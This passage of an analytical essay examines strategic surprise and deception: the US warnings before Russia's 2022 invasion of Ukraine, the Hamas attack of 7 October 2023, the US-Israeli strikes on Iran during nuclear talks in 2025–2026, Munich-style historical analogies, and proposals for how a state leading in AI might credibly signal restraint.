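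The American policy of warning publicly of an invasion did not deter Putin or convince Zelensky, who asked Biden in January 2022 to calm the messaging because it was frightening the markets. Naming dates was also a weakness. Biden told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, and Russian officials mocked him when the day passed quietly. He was eight days off, a small error given how often attackers postpone.

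Britain and the United States used the warning time to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons and prepare sanctions, and the West imposed severe ones within days of the invasion. The CIA's director, William Burns, later said the accuracy of the warnings had helped hold the alliance together. Russia's claims that Ukraine was committing genocide in the east persuaded few Western governments, though it's hard to know how many they would have persuaded without the warnings. Teirila points out in *Deterrence by Exposure* that the West was also threatening sanctions and using ordinary diplomacy alongside the warnings.

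The policy's reputation also depends on the war having happened. If Putin had sent his troops home in February, the Americans would have said that exposing his plans had stopped him, the French would have said that he had never meant to attack, and no published evidence could have settled the argument.

### What the forecasters said

Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022), in *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?*, compared what Western think tanks had written about Russia and Ukraine in 2021. Of the nine assessments in their table, they rate two as finding an invasion likely or relatively likely, two as finding it possible in the longer term, and five as finding it unlikely. They misattribute one of the five, crediting Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations with a passage doubting that Putin was serious, though their footnote cites a report by Frederick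 Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War. Gressel himself wrote on 21 December that the American estimates seemed accurate and that Russia could launch a large invasion in January or February.

The same study counted 662 items in the American media and 164 in the British media that mentioned war between Russia and Ukraine in 2021. Headlines changed from questions about whether war was possible to warnings that Russia might invade. Such changes are weaker evidence than Davlikanova and Kompantseva claim when they call them unmistakable. Coverage also surged in April 2021, when no invasion followed, and much of the November coverage repeated what the US government was telling reporters, so it added little to the government's own warning.

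Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, examined why experts had failed to predict the invasion, and admitted that they too had thought it unlikely. They found that most forecasters expected Putin to be deterred by sanctions, casualties, the difficulty of occupying a hostile country and the danger to his own rule. These harms turned out to be real, but the forecasters missed that Putin had become more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s and was confident the harm would be small.

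Two people with the same values can disagree about whether an attack is worthwhile if they judge the risks differently. Suppose that both value Russian control of Ukraine at 100 and the harm to Russia from a long war with heavy sanctions at 200. An analyst who puts the chance of a long war at 60% expects Russia to lose 20 by attacking. Putin, if he puts it at 20%, expects to gain 60. He had some grounds for optimism, since the sanctions after 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas. Driedger and Polianskii note that Russia did not move its reserves out of Western institutions beforehand, which suggests that its leaders did not expect to lose them. This would have been hard to interpret at the time, because a government that planned no war would also have left its reserves there.

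Some forecasters had qualified their predictions. Henry Hale, an American specialist on Russian public opinion, thought an invasion might not happen if Putin understood the domestic risks, "as one hopes he does". Kagan's group advised readers to look for solid evidence that Putin's calculations had changed. These forecasts did better than the unqualified ones because they stated the assumption they depended on.

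Both studies concentrated on work in English. In Germany, the political scientist Carlo Masala said in mid-November that he thought an invasion was likely. International relations scholars also look better in a poll that opened on 16 December, in which 203 of 362 expected Russia to use force in Ukraine beyond where it was already operating. But *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, notes that a limited action would have counted as a yes and that the pollsters did not ask about a full-scale invasion. *Ukraine Warcasting* describes a similar difficulty in comparing prediction markets, since each used a slightly different question and a different end date.

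### Hamas and the quiet border

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, ran ministries and paid salaries, and Israeli officials came to judge it as they would a state with something to lose. After an eleven-day war with Israel in May 2021, Hamas mostly held back, staying out of the fighting when Israel attacked a smaller armed group in Gaza, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and again in May 2023. Israel let about 18,000 Gazans in to work, and Qatar sent money to Gaza with Israel's consent. In September 2023 protests broke out at the border fence, and Hamas let them die down once Israel reopened the crossing for workers. On 1 October Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said on the radio that Hamas was very restrained.

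At about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets and sent its men through the fence between Gaza and Israel. They and others who followed killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages.

A source close to Hamas told Reuters the next day that the movement had spent months giving Israel the impression that it did not want a fight. This claim deserves the same caution as Tojo's remark on the day of Pearl Harbor. Hamas may also have wanted the permits and the money for their own sake. Still, staying out of two rounds of fighting was at the least very useful to it while it prepared a much larger one.

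Russia lied about the purpose of an army that other governments could see. They argued only about its intent, and a denial could tell them little about that. Hamas relied mainly on restraint, which had lasted for more than two years. People usually trust conduct more than words, but this restraint was weak evidence of what Hamas intended. Suppose that after May 2021 an Israeli analyst gave a 50% chance that Hamas wanted to govern quietly, 40% that it wanted another ordinary rocket war before long, and 10% that it was planning a mass attack. Suppose also that the chance of Hamas staying out of both later rounds of fighting was 80% if it wanted to govern quietly, 20% if it wanted a rocket war, and 90% if it was planning a mass attack. Its restraint should then have lowered the analyst's estimate for a rocket war, but raised the estimate for quiet government to about 70% and for a mass attack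 to about 16%.

Like Russia, Hamas made some of its preparations in the open. It filmed joint exercises with other groups, some of them practising raids on mock Israeli positions, and published the videos. More than a year before the attack, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan of about forty pages, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall. It called for rocket fire, drone attacks on the border cameras and a mass assault through the fence. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. The officers who read the plan saw it as an ambition beyond Hamas's abilities, so Hamas mainly needed to hide that it had become able to carry it out and when it would attack.

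### What the Israeli inquiries found

In February 2025 the Israeli army published its main findings on the October 2023 attack. It had believed that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel, and that Hamas could cross the border at eight points at most, when it actually had more than sixty routes. The army also concluded that Hamas had come close to attacking three times before and had put it off for unknown reasons. Those delays would have made an accurate warning look false, as Hitler's delays in invading the Soviet Union had in the spring of 1941.

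On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Hamas men had activated Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers consulted in the early hours and thought an exercise was more likely than an attack. They did not substantially reinforce the border, and many soldiers were on holiday leave.

The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, reported in March 2025 that it could have prevented the massacre had it acted differently. It had believed that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza while stirring up violence in the West Bank. It also blamed government policy, including the Qatari money, for letting Hamas build up its forces. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office rejected the report. Each body had a motive to spread the blame, as Zeira did after 1973, but their admissions of their own failures are fairly strong evidence. In November 2025 a panel of former officers led by a retired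 general, Sami Turgeman, judged several of the army's own investigations inadequate.

Itai Shapira, writing for the Modern War Institute, compares the 2023 failure with that of October 1973 and adds that in 2023 Israel could not even imagine a mass invasion from Gaza. The Agranat Commission published its first findings within six months of the 1973 war. At the start of 2026, more than two years after the Hamas attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and Netanyahu's coalition was promoting a bill to let politicians choose the investigators.

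## Attacks on Iran during nuclear talks, 2025 and 2026

Israel launched a surprise attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, twenty months after Hamas's surprise attack on Israel. Israel killed much of Iran's military leadership two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The United States and Iran resumed talks in February 2026. On 28 February, two days after a meeting in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Historians have no documents on these attacks comparable to the secret German orders for the attack on Poland. Most of the evidence comes from officials who spoke afterwards, usually anonymously.

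### The signs before 13 June 2025

In April 2025 Steve Witkoff, a property developer serving as President Donald Trump's envoy, began talks with the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, through Omani mediators. Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at high purity, a bomb. He gave Iran sixty days to agree.

Israel had been preparing an attack since the previous autumn, according to Axios' *Israel's strike on Iran was 8 months in the making* (2025). Netanyahu said on television that he had chosen war months before June and had begun planning for surprise in April, as The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* reports.

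Berman's *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran* lists misleading signs that one unnamed Israeli official described on the day of the attack. In December *The Washington Post* and the television programme *Frontline* published a longer investigation, which Ynet's *Operation Narnia* summarises. JNS, a Jewish news agency, dates the start of the deception campaign to late May.

| Sign | What the public heard | What lay behind it |
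|---|---|---|
| Trump's call with Netanyahu, 9 June | Israel's Channel 12 reported that Trump had told Netanyahu to drop any attack while talks continued | Untrue, Berman's official said. Two Israeli officials told Axios that the two leaders had been coordinating the attack |
| Progress on hostages, 10 June | Netanyahu announced "significant progress" towards freeing hostages in Gaza, and officials said that Thursday's cabinet meeting would discuss it | Misdirection, according to Berman's official |
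| The envoys' trip | Israel said that a senior minister and the head of the Mossad would see Witkoff before the next talks | Berman concluded that nobody had ever scheduled the meeting |
| Talks on Sunday 15 June | The Americans and Iranians were to hold another round in Oman | Part of a ruse, in Ynet's summary, though Iran had agreed to the meeting |
| Netanyahu's weekend | On 12 June his office said that he would still take a short holiday in the north | Part of a show of normality, in Berman's account |
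| The family wedding | Police put up roadblocks around the hall where Netanyahu's son was to marry the following week | A real wedding, which led many people to think an attack unlikely, Berman writes |
| A quarrel between the allies | Israeli journalists reported that Trump was holding Netanyahu back | Netanyahu's office fed them the story, according to JNS |

Some of these signs were genuine. Araghchi himself had announced on 11 June that talks would resume on Sunday. Riboua (2025), in *How Israel’s Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, calls those talks fictitious and places the wedding in Galilee, apparently confusing it with the holiday. It would be more accurate to say that the talks were scheduled but Israel knew they would not take place.

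The talks scheduled for Sunday probably did the most to reassure Iran's leaders. For *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes’ extensive toll, officials say*, Fassihi interviewed half a dozen senior Iranian officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guards, all unnamed. They said that Iran's leaders had been planning for more than a week for an Israeli attack if the talks failed, but never expected one before Sunday. The leaders dismissed reports of an imminent attack as Israeli propaganda meant to win concessions. Senior commanders slept at home on the night of the attack. The head of the Guards' aerospace force met his staff at a base in Tehran, despite an order not to gather in one place, and Israel bombed the base.

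Stalin assumed in 1941 that Hitler would make demands before attacking, and the Iranians similarly assumed that Israel would not attack until the talks had failed. According to The National (2025), they also believed that Israel could not attack without American knowledge and backing. That belief made them feel safe while Trump was negotiating.

It's unclear how much of the quarrel between Trump and Netanyahu was invented. According to Al-Monitor (2025), Trump opposed an Israeli attack up to 13 June. Israeli officials told Axios that he had only pretended to oppose it and that they had "a clear U.S. green light", which the American side did not confirm. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the attack unilateral. Israel had a motive to claim American support, since it gained if Iran thought the United States backed it, and the United States had a motive to deny involvement, since it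 had troops within range of Iranian missiles. Several accounts agree that Trump blocked an earlier Israeli plan in the spring, so my best reading is that the disagreement was real and that Israel kept it alive in the press after it had mostly ended.

*The Ultimate Deception* (Doran, 2025) argues that there was hardly any deception. Trump set a sixty-day deadline, threatened force and meant it, and Israel attacked just after the deadline passed. Khamenei did not believe him because earlier American presidents had treated their own red lines as openings for bargaining. Doran is right that the threat was public and true. But both sides had agreed to meet on the Sunday after the deadline, which greatly weakened the warning because the Iranians could reasonably take the meeting as an extension.

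### "Within the next two weeks"

Trump praised the Israeli attack within hours, but he also spent a few days seeking a deal. On 15 June, according to Ynet's summary, Qatar passed Iran an American offer to lift all sanctions if Iran stopped supporting its armed allies and converted its enrichment plants. Iran rejected it. Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025) describes a plan for Vice-President JD Vance and Witkoff to meet Iranian officials in Istanbul. The plan collapsed because nobody could reach Khamenei, who was hiding from Israeli assassins, to get his approval.

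On 19 June 2025 Trump's press secretary read out a statement in which he said there was a "substantial chance of negotiations" and that he would decide whether to attack "within the next two weeks" (Kingston and Walsh, *Trump said he was giving Iran a window*, 2025). He gave the order less than thirty hours later, within the period he had stated, so the statement was literally true. *Shifting views and misdirection* (The New York Times, 2025) nevertheless calls it "almost entirely a deception", because he had all but made up his mind by the 17th.

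The Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, later said on the record that Trump had told Netanyahu the same evening that he had decided to attack. Bob reports this in *Israel's target bank in Iran expanded after US showed interest*, which dates the statement a day too early. An unnamed American official told Axios that Trump would still have called off the mission if he had seen a diplomatic opening. Both claims could be true, since Trump had cancelled strikes on Iran at the last minute in 2019 and could have recalled these bombers until Saturday afternoon.

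The statement also repaired some of the damage Trump had done to the operation's secrecy. He had told everyone to leave Tehran and demanded unconditional surrender, and one military official called him the biggest threat to secrecy. Planners sent a group of B-2 bombers west towards Guam in view of flight trackers, while seven others flew east to Iran with their transponders off. Iran did not fire on the seven, but Israel had already destroyed much of its air defence, so they might have got through without any deception.

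### Two tracks, December 2025 to February 2026

In late December 2025 protests broke out across Iran, and the government killed thousands of people while suppressing the protests. Trump promised the protesters help. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* reconstructs what followed, mostly from accounts that unnamed American and allied officials gave after the attack.

| Date | Talks | Preparations for war |
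|---|---|---|
| Late December | None | Netanyahu discusses a new attack with Trump in Florida, tentatively for May |
| 14 January | None | Trump nearly orders strikes, then orders a military build-up and secret planning with Israel |
| 6 February | Talks resume in Oman | Warships and aircraft continue to arrive |
| 17 February | Second round, in Geneva | Planners prepare to attack on Saturday 21 February |
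| 21 February | None | The attack does not take place, and the allies look to the next Saturday |
| 26 February | Third round, in Geneva, with a final American offer | Forces are ready |
| 27 February | Oman's foreign minister pleads with Vance in Washington for more time | Trump decides to attack |
| 28 February | Both sides had expected to meet again within days | The attack begins |

### Was Geneva a ruse?

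On the day of the attack, an unnamed Israeli defence official said that the allies had planned it for months and chosen the date weeks earlier (Reuters, *Israel's operation against Iran was coordinated with US, Israeli official says*, 2026). The Israeli military confirmed the months of planning (ABC News, *US-Israeli operation against Iran was in the works for months, IDF says*, 2026). Katz said publicly that Israel had first planned to attack in mid-2026 but moved the operation up to February (AFP, *Israel initially planned to strike Iran in mid-2026*, 2026). Israel Hayom (2026) claims, citing conversations with unnamed officials, that Trump made his decision after the December meeting.

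Months of planning don't prove that Trump had decided. The claim about the date is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't fit easily with Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), where officials say the allies postponed the attack from 21 February, partly because of bad weather. The defence official may have meant the original date. Fortune (2026) reports that Vance told *The Washington Post* on 26 February that Trump had not decided whether to attack. Vance was one of the few officials to speak under his own name before the attack, but a vice-president who knew a surprise attack was planned would have said the same.

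Three American and Israeli officials told Axios that the talks were at first "not a complete ruse". Another said the Americans had explicitly warned the Iranians of strikes if they did not make real progress very quickly. That claim is believable because Trump was making similar threats in public. Israeli officials contradicted one another about the last meeting in Geneva. One said its purpose was to let time pass until the new attack date, while another said it was genuine and Trump could have postponed the attack again.

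These officials had different reasons to slant their accounts. Someone proud of the surprise has reason to claim that every step was planned, as Tojo did in 1941, while an American hoping for new talks has reason to claim good faith. On 1 March Trump was already saying that he had agreed to talk to Iran's new leaders.

A government can set a date for an attack and still negotiate sincerely, as the recall order to Japan's carriers in 1941 showed. How likely Trump was to cancel therefore matters more than when he chose the day. His envoys, Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, asked Iran to stop enriching for ten years and then to accept a symbolic programme, in exchange for free nuclear fuel. Axios reports that they already suspected no deal was possible. Trump would probably have called off the attack if Iran had given in on enrichment, but nobody in Washington seems to have expected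 that. By 26 February the talks served mainly as cover for the attack, whatever the envoys hoped.

### Oman, Iran and the American charges

Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, told CBS News after the Geneva meeting that the two sides had made "substantial progress" and that a deal was within reach, according to *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). He said Iran had promised never to hold material for a bomb. After the attack he wrote that he was dismayed. He was the only neutral person in the room, but he was also trying to stop a war. Marcus Schneider, an analyst quoted in DW's *Why did diplomacy fail between the US and Iran?* (2026), saw his optimism as a last attempt to stop it.

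Araghchi said that the United States had "attacked us in the middle of negotiation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026). Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years, then resume it under international inspection to fuel research reactors, without accumulating enriched gas. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium.

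American officials replied that Iran was the side acting in bad faith. One called its conduct "games, tricks, stall-tactics". They said Iran had secretly stockpiled uranium at the Tehran Research Reactor while pretending to make medicines, was rebuilding its bombed plants, and had refused to discuss missiles.

Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, checked these charges for the Arms Control Association, an American group, against recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings. The reactor held 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, about seven or eight years' supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear inspectorate, had published that amount in May 2025 and visited the site that December. The director of national intelligence told Congress in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its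 enrichment capability. Witkoff had himself agreed to leave missiles to talks between Iran and its neighbours.

So the charge of concealment fails for the reactor. But Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June, in breach of its obligations, and Davenport concedes that Iran's proposal was too loose to be a good barrier to building a bomb. Whether Iran was stalling is more a matter of judgement. Davenport reads the proposal as an opening offer. Nate Swanson, who had worked on the American negotiations the year before, told the Inquirer that the talks were not a feint and that a deal was never close, because Iran was bargaining within the terms of the 2015 agreement and Trump wanted something different.

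### Surprise despite a public build-up

On 28 January Trump had written that a "massive Armada" was heading for Iran, and its arrival was publicly visible. Israel had also attacked Iran just before a planned round of talks eight months earlier. Iran's leaders knew that war was possible, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases soon after the attack began.

The Iranians could not tell from the build-up whether Trump would attack, because he would have needed the same ships to frighten Iran into a deal. He had pulled back in January, and 21 February had passed quietly. An Israeli intelligence official told Axios that the Iranians "thought he wouldn't take action". Diplomacy was again scheduled, with both sides expecting more talks the following week and Rubio due in Israel on the Monday.

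Khamenei misjudged the day of the attack. He met his advisers above ground every Saturday, and Israel chose the date to catch him at one of these meetings. Semafor's *US, Israel attacks on Iran were long-planned, report says* (2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras long before and knew his movements well. An Israeli intelligence official said the allies wanted to signal that no attack was imminent so that Khamenei and the others would feel safe.

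If the chance of an attack was 3% on any given day in the second half of February, Khamenei could sensibly have gone to work each morning, yet the chance of an attack over the fourteen days would have been about 35%. He could easily have moved one regular meeting, whereas staying in a bunker for weeks would have been very hard for a head of state.

In Axelrod's model of surprise, a government can use its credibility to deceive only once, but meetings scheduled for a few days after each attack misled Iran twice in nine months. Perhaps this was because the Iranians had relied on their belief that Trump wanted a deal more than a war, and never on his honesty. The first attack had not destroyed that belief, since he stopped the fighting after twelve days and asked them to negotiate.

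### Justified stratagem or bad faith

Riboua presents the June deception as a model for the United States, arguing that surprise kept Iran from carrying out its plans for retaliation and so prevented a wider war. That looked plausible in the summer of 2025. Eight months later the allies attacked Iran again, and this time it struck back across the region and severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

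American officials defended the February attack differently, saying that Iran could have prevented it with a serious offer. If the threat was clear and the United States had offered terms, Iran had a choice. But the Americans did not say how long Iran had to decide, and Davenport thinks that either Iran misjudged the time it had or Witkoff failed to tell it.

Ali Khan, a retired law professor, argues in JURIST's *How the Trump Administration's Iran Strategy Backfired* that hard bargaining is compatible with good faith, but creating an expectation while planning to defeat it is not. He writes that deception may be lawful on the battlefield but has no place in negotiations. He also rejects the defence that Israel, which struck first in 2025, was not a party to the talks, comparing the US role to luring a victim to a place where an accomplice is waiting.

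Khan's moral argument is stronger than his legal one. International courts have held that states with a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, but no treaty obliged the United States to hold these talks, and it would be hard to prove what Trump intended on a given day. A court would more likely ask whether the attack itself was lawful, and Davenport says it was not. The Hague rule of 1907 requires explicit warning before hostilities, and an American lawyer could at least argue that Trump's threats were such a warning.

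Brett Bruen, who served in Barack Obama's White House, told the Inquirer that foreign leaders would find it increasingly hard to take Trump at his word and would hesitate to make real concessions. Iran's actions soon provided some evidence for this.

### Negotiating after two surprises

In March 2026, during the war, Trump proposed talks in Pakistan. Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* reports that Iranian officials told the mediators they had been tricked twice and didn't "want to be fooled again". The Iranians took the American reinforcements then on their way as a sign of another ruse. Trump's advisers said he was simply negotiating from strength.

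Both explanations fit the reinforcements, so Iran had little evidence to judge by except the two earlier rounds of talks, which had both ended in attack. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Egypt's call-ups, the chance that a third round would end the same way was 75%. The White House offered Vice-President Vance's possible attendance as proof of sincerity, but his presence would have given the Iranians some protection only until he flew home.

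Iran still agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, because it wanted to end the war and a government already being bombed risks less by talking than one at peace. The suspicion persisted into June. On 7 June Israel struck Beirut and Iran fired missiles at Israel. Trump reportedly asked Netanyahu not to retaliate, but Israel then bombed Iran. The Week's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) reports that Raja News, an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards, called the reported disagreement a "tactical deception" and criticized Iranian media for believing it.

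Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026), citing American and Israeli officials and Trump himself, gives a different version, in which Trump really had objected and the next day persuaded Netanyahu to cancel a much larger wave of strikes. The cancellation is the best evidence that the quarrel was genuine, because Israel would have gone ahead if it had only been trying to lull Iran. Still, Raja News had reason to be suspicious, because officials had planted a story about just such a telephone call a year earlier, which made it harder for Iran to believe in a real quarrel. Middle East Eye's *US and Israel 'planted' media leaks alleging tensions before Iran attack* had since raised the question of how far to trust scoops about the two leaders.

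The two governments still reached an agreement, although Iran's foreign ministry spoke of "deep mistrust" when it announced the framework, according to AFP's *Iran's foreign ministry says 'deep mistrust' in US remains despite deal* (2026). On 18 June they signed a memorandum to end the war and settle the nuclear question within sixty days. Less than three weeks later, on 7 and 8 July, American forces struck Iran, citing Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and Trump declared the memorandum over. Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) counts thirteen further nights of strikes that month. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Control of the strait was the immediate cause of the collapse, so the earlier deceptions were not solely to blame,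 but neither government assumed the other was acting in good faith.

In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran no longer trusted the United States after two attacks during talks (Press TV's *Pezeshkian* (2026)). Quiet diplomacy still continued. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that in November, after his party did badly in the midterm elections, Trump suggested that talks might avert another round of heavy fighting. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain* reports some progress in talks through Qatar.

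By early December the talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and an Iranian naval commander said that traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). On 6 December Araghchi said that Iran had never left the negotiating table and that "it was the Americans who bombed" it, as translated in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In 2025 Iran had entered talks on the basis of a letter from Trump. This time Araghchi wanted Washington either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building steps before technical talks could begin, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

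## How these cases are used as analogies, from Munich to artificial intelligence

Araghchi was arguing from his own country's experience. Leaders more often argue from another country's history, and since 1945 American and British leaders have drawn above all on Munich. Writers who now ask whether rivals could trust a state with a commanding lead in artificial intelligence (AI) draw mostly on the nuclear age, although their problem is close to Chamberlain's.

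### What an analogy does

Reasoning by analogy means inferring that two situations alike in one respect will be alike in another. For example, a dictator in 1938 demanded territory, promised to ask for no more and then went to war, so one might infer that a later dictator who makes the same demand and promise will probably go to war too. *Another Munich crisis?* in The Strategist points out that this kind of inference has the same structure and weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq.

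In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether leaders reason from historical analogies or decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. He studied the American decision in 1965 to fight in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. He concluded that analogies helped officials define the problem, judge the stakes and compare the options by their chances of success, risks and morality.

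Three analogies mattered most in the American debate over whether to fight in Vietnam. Munich gave officials a reason to fight, because it implied that a concession would invite further demands. The Korean War suggested that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country, but it also suggested caution, since China had entered that war when the Americans approached its border. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954, was an argument for staying out. Under Secretary of State George Ball was the main advocate of that argument, but he lost the debate.

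Khong's best evidence is the kind of war that President Lyndon Johnson chose. A president who only wanted an excuse could have cited Munich to justify a war of any size. Johnson raised the pressure on North Vietnam gradually, as someone worried about repeating Korea would. He might have feared China without the Korean analogy, but his advisers kept discussing that fear in terms of Korea.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May suggested a way to make such arguments more rigorous. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their method. Officials should first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, officials should list the likenesses and differences, and May thought they should keep talking until they had at least three of each. They should also ask what new evidence would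 change their minds. A history outline from NASA recommends much the same steps.

Neustadt and May took President John F. Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 as their model. His advisers raised and dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade, but kept one between a sudden American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against the strike. Kennedy used the comparison to judge his own conduct, so it did not matter how much the Soviet leaders resembled Japanese ones.

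### Munich after Munich

The earlier Munich calculation depended mainly on q, the chance that the other side's assurance is true, and on how bad a later war (L) would be compared with war now (W). People who invoke Munich in effect assume that q is zero and L is well above W. For Hitler, q was close to zero, though historians still argue about L. People who apply the analogy to anyone else need evidence for both assumptions.

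Harry Truman invoked Munich to justify sending troops to Korea in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Appeasement Is Underrated*. The comparison fitted in one respect, because apparent weakness had invited an attack. Stalin approved the North's invasion only after he came to think the Americans would probably stay out. But nobody had to decide whether to trust an assurance, because North Korea had already crossed the border. Neustadt and May supported Truman's initial decision to intervene but faulted his analogies, according to The New York Review of Books. Munich also gave no guidance on when to stop, and that autumn Truman let his forces advance towards China.

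The comparison fitted Suez much worse. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the canal. Anthony Eden, by then the British prime minister, had heard Hitler lie about his air force in 1935 and thought Nasser was another such dictator. But Egypt was not a great power, so L was small. After British troops landed and withdrew, Egypt kept the canal, ran it competently and compensated the shareholders.

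Eden's government was itself practising deception. In October 1956 British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then step in, posing as peacemakers. In December Eden told the House of Commons that he had not known in advance that Israel would attack.

In July 1965 Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, told President Johnson's advisers that hesitating over Vietnam resembled the passivity of the 1930s. Johnson later said that leaving Vietnam would have meant doing what Chamberlain did. Chamberlain had mistaken Hitler for a nationalist who would stop once he had united his own people. That description fit the leaders of North Vietnam fairly well. They won in 1975, the year communists also took power in Laos and Cambodia, but communist rule spread no further in the region,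 and within four years united Vietnam was fighting both Cambodia and China.

In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush had some grounds for comparing Saddam Hussein with Hitler, because Saddam had just broken a promise and seized all of Kuwait. The comparison was weaker by 2003, when Iraq had lost a war, lived under sanctions for twelve years and readmitted inspectors. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) recounts that supporters of the invasion cited Munich and opponents cited Vietnam. In *Using and Misusing History*, Record judged that the supporters had misused Munich, and that Vietnam was the better guide to the trouble the Americans later had in building a state and keeping public support.

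The Munich analogy did particular harm in 2003 because Saddam's denial of having weapons of mass destruction was true. Anyone who sets q at zero will reject a true statement as readily as a false one. Critics also reversed the comparison, saying that the Bush administration was behaving more like Hitler in 1938, an argument Conolly Smith examines. The reversed comparison fits no better, because Bush openly threatened Iraq for months and did not plan to annex it.

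According to Record, no other state has posed a threat equal to Hitler's. If he is right, people who invoke Munich have been treating the most extreme case as typical. A critic writing for Responsible Statecraft complains that during the Cold War every peace deal was compared to Munich and every disputed territory to the Sudetenland. People made the comparison again over Ukraine, with better reason than over Suez, because Putin had repeatedly made false denials. But Russia has nuclear weapons, so a war with it could do far more harm than any war Chamberlain faced.

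### Promising restraint over artificial intelligence

Some researchers think that AI able to outperform people at most mental work could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to get its way in everything. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but a rival that feared this outcome might attack first, as Hitler feared in February 1933 that France would. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

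They think private diplomatic assurances would not be enough, because a government can give them whether or not it is sincere. Regular talks might still shift a rival's estimate of its intentions a little, and would provide a channel for negotiating something firmer. Good conduct while others can punish a government is also weak evidence of how it would act once they could not, and its aims may change as its power grows.

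Patell and Guest therefore look for acts that cost something, and sort them by when the state pays and whether it can avoid paying.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold it to | A dominant state may not fear their anger |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a gesture | An aggressor would pay it too |
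| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressor would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The sum may be too small to matter to a very rich state |

Their mathematical model shows why sunk costs fail to reassure. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival will attack unless it sees a signal, that the United States would lose 20 in this war, and that using the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 for the signal, to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, to avoid the war and gain the 100, so it can copy any signal that a restrained government would buy. Gorbachev's promised withdrawal of tank divisions was better evidence because it would have hurt an aggressor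 more than a peaceful state.

A penalty for breaking the promise works even if it doesn't reveal which governments are honest. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its word. But someone must be able to impose the penalty on a state that, by assumption, can defeat everyone.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Congress could demand more say over a first strike, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

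Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that would disable important American assets if the United States struck first. They also suggest housing many American AI chips abroad, where Americans could use them remotely but the host country could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might recapture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such arrangements today.

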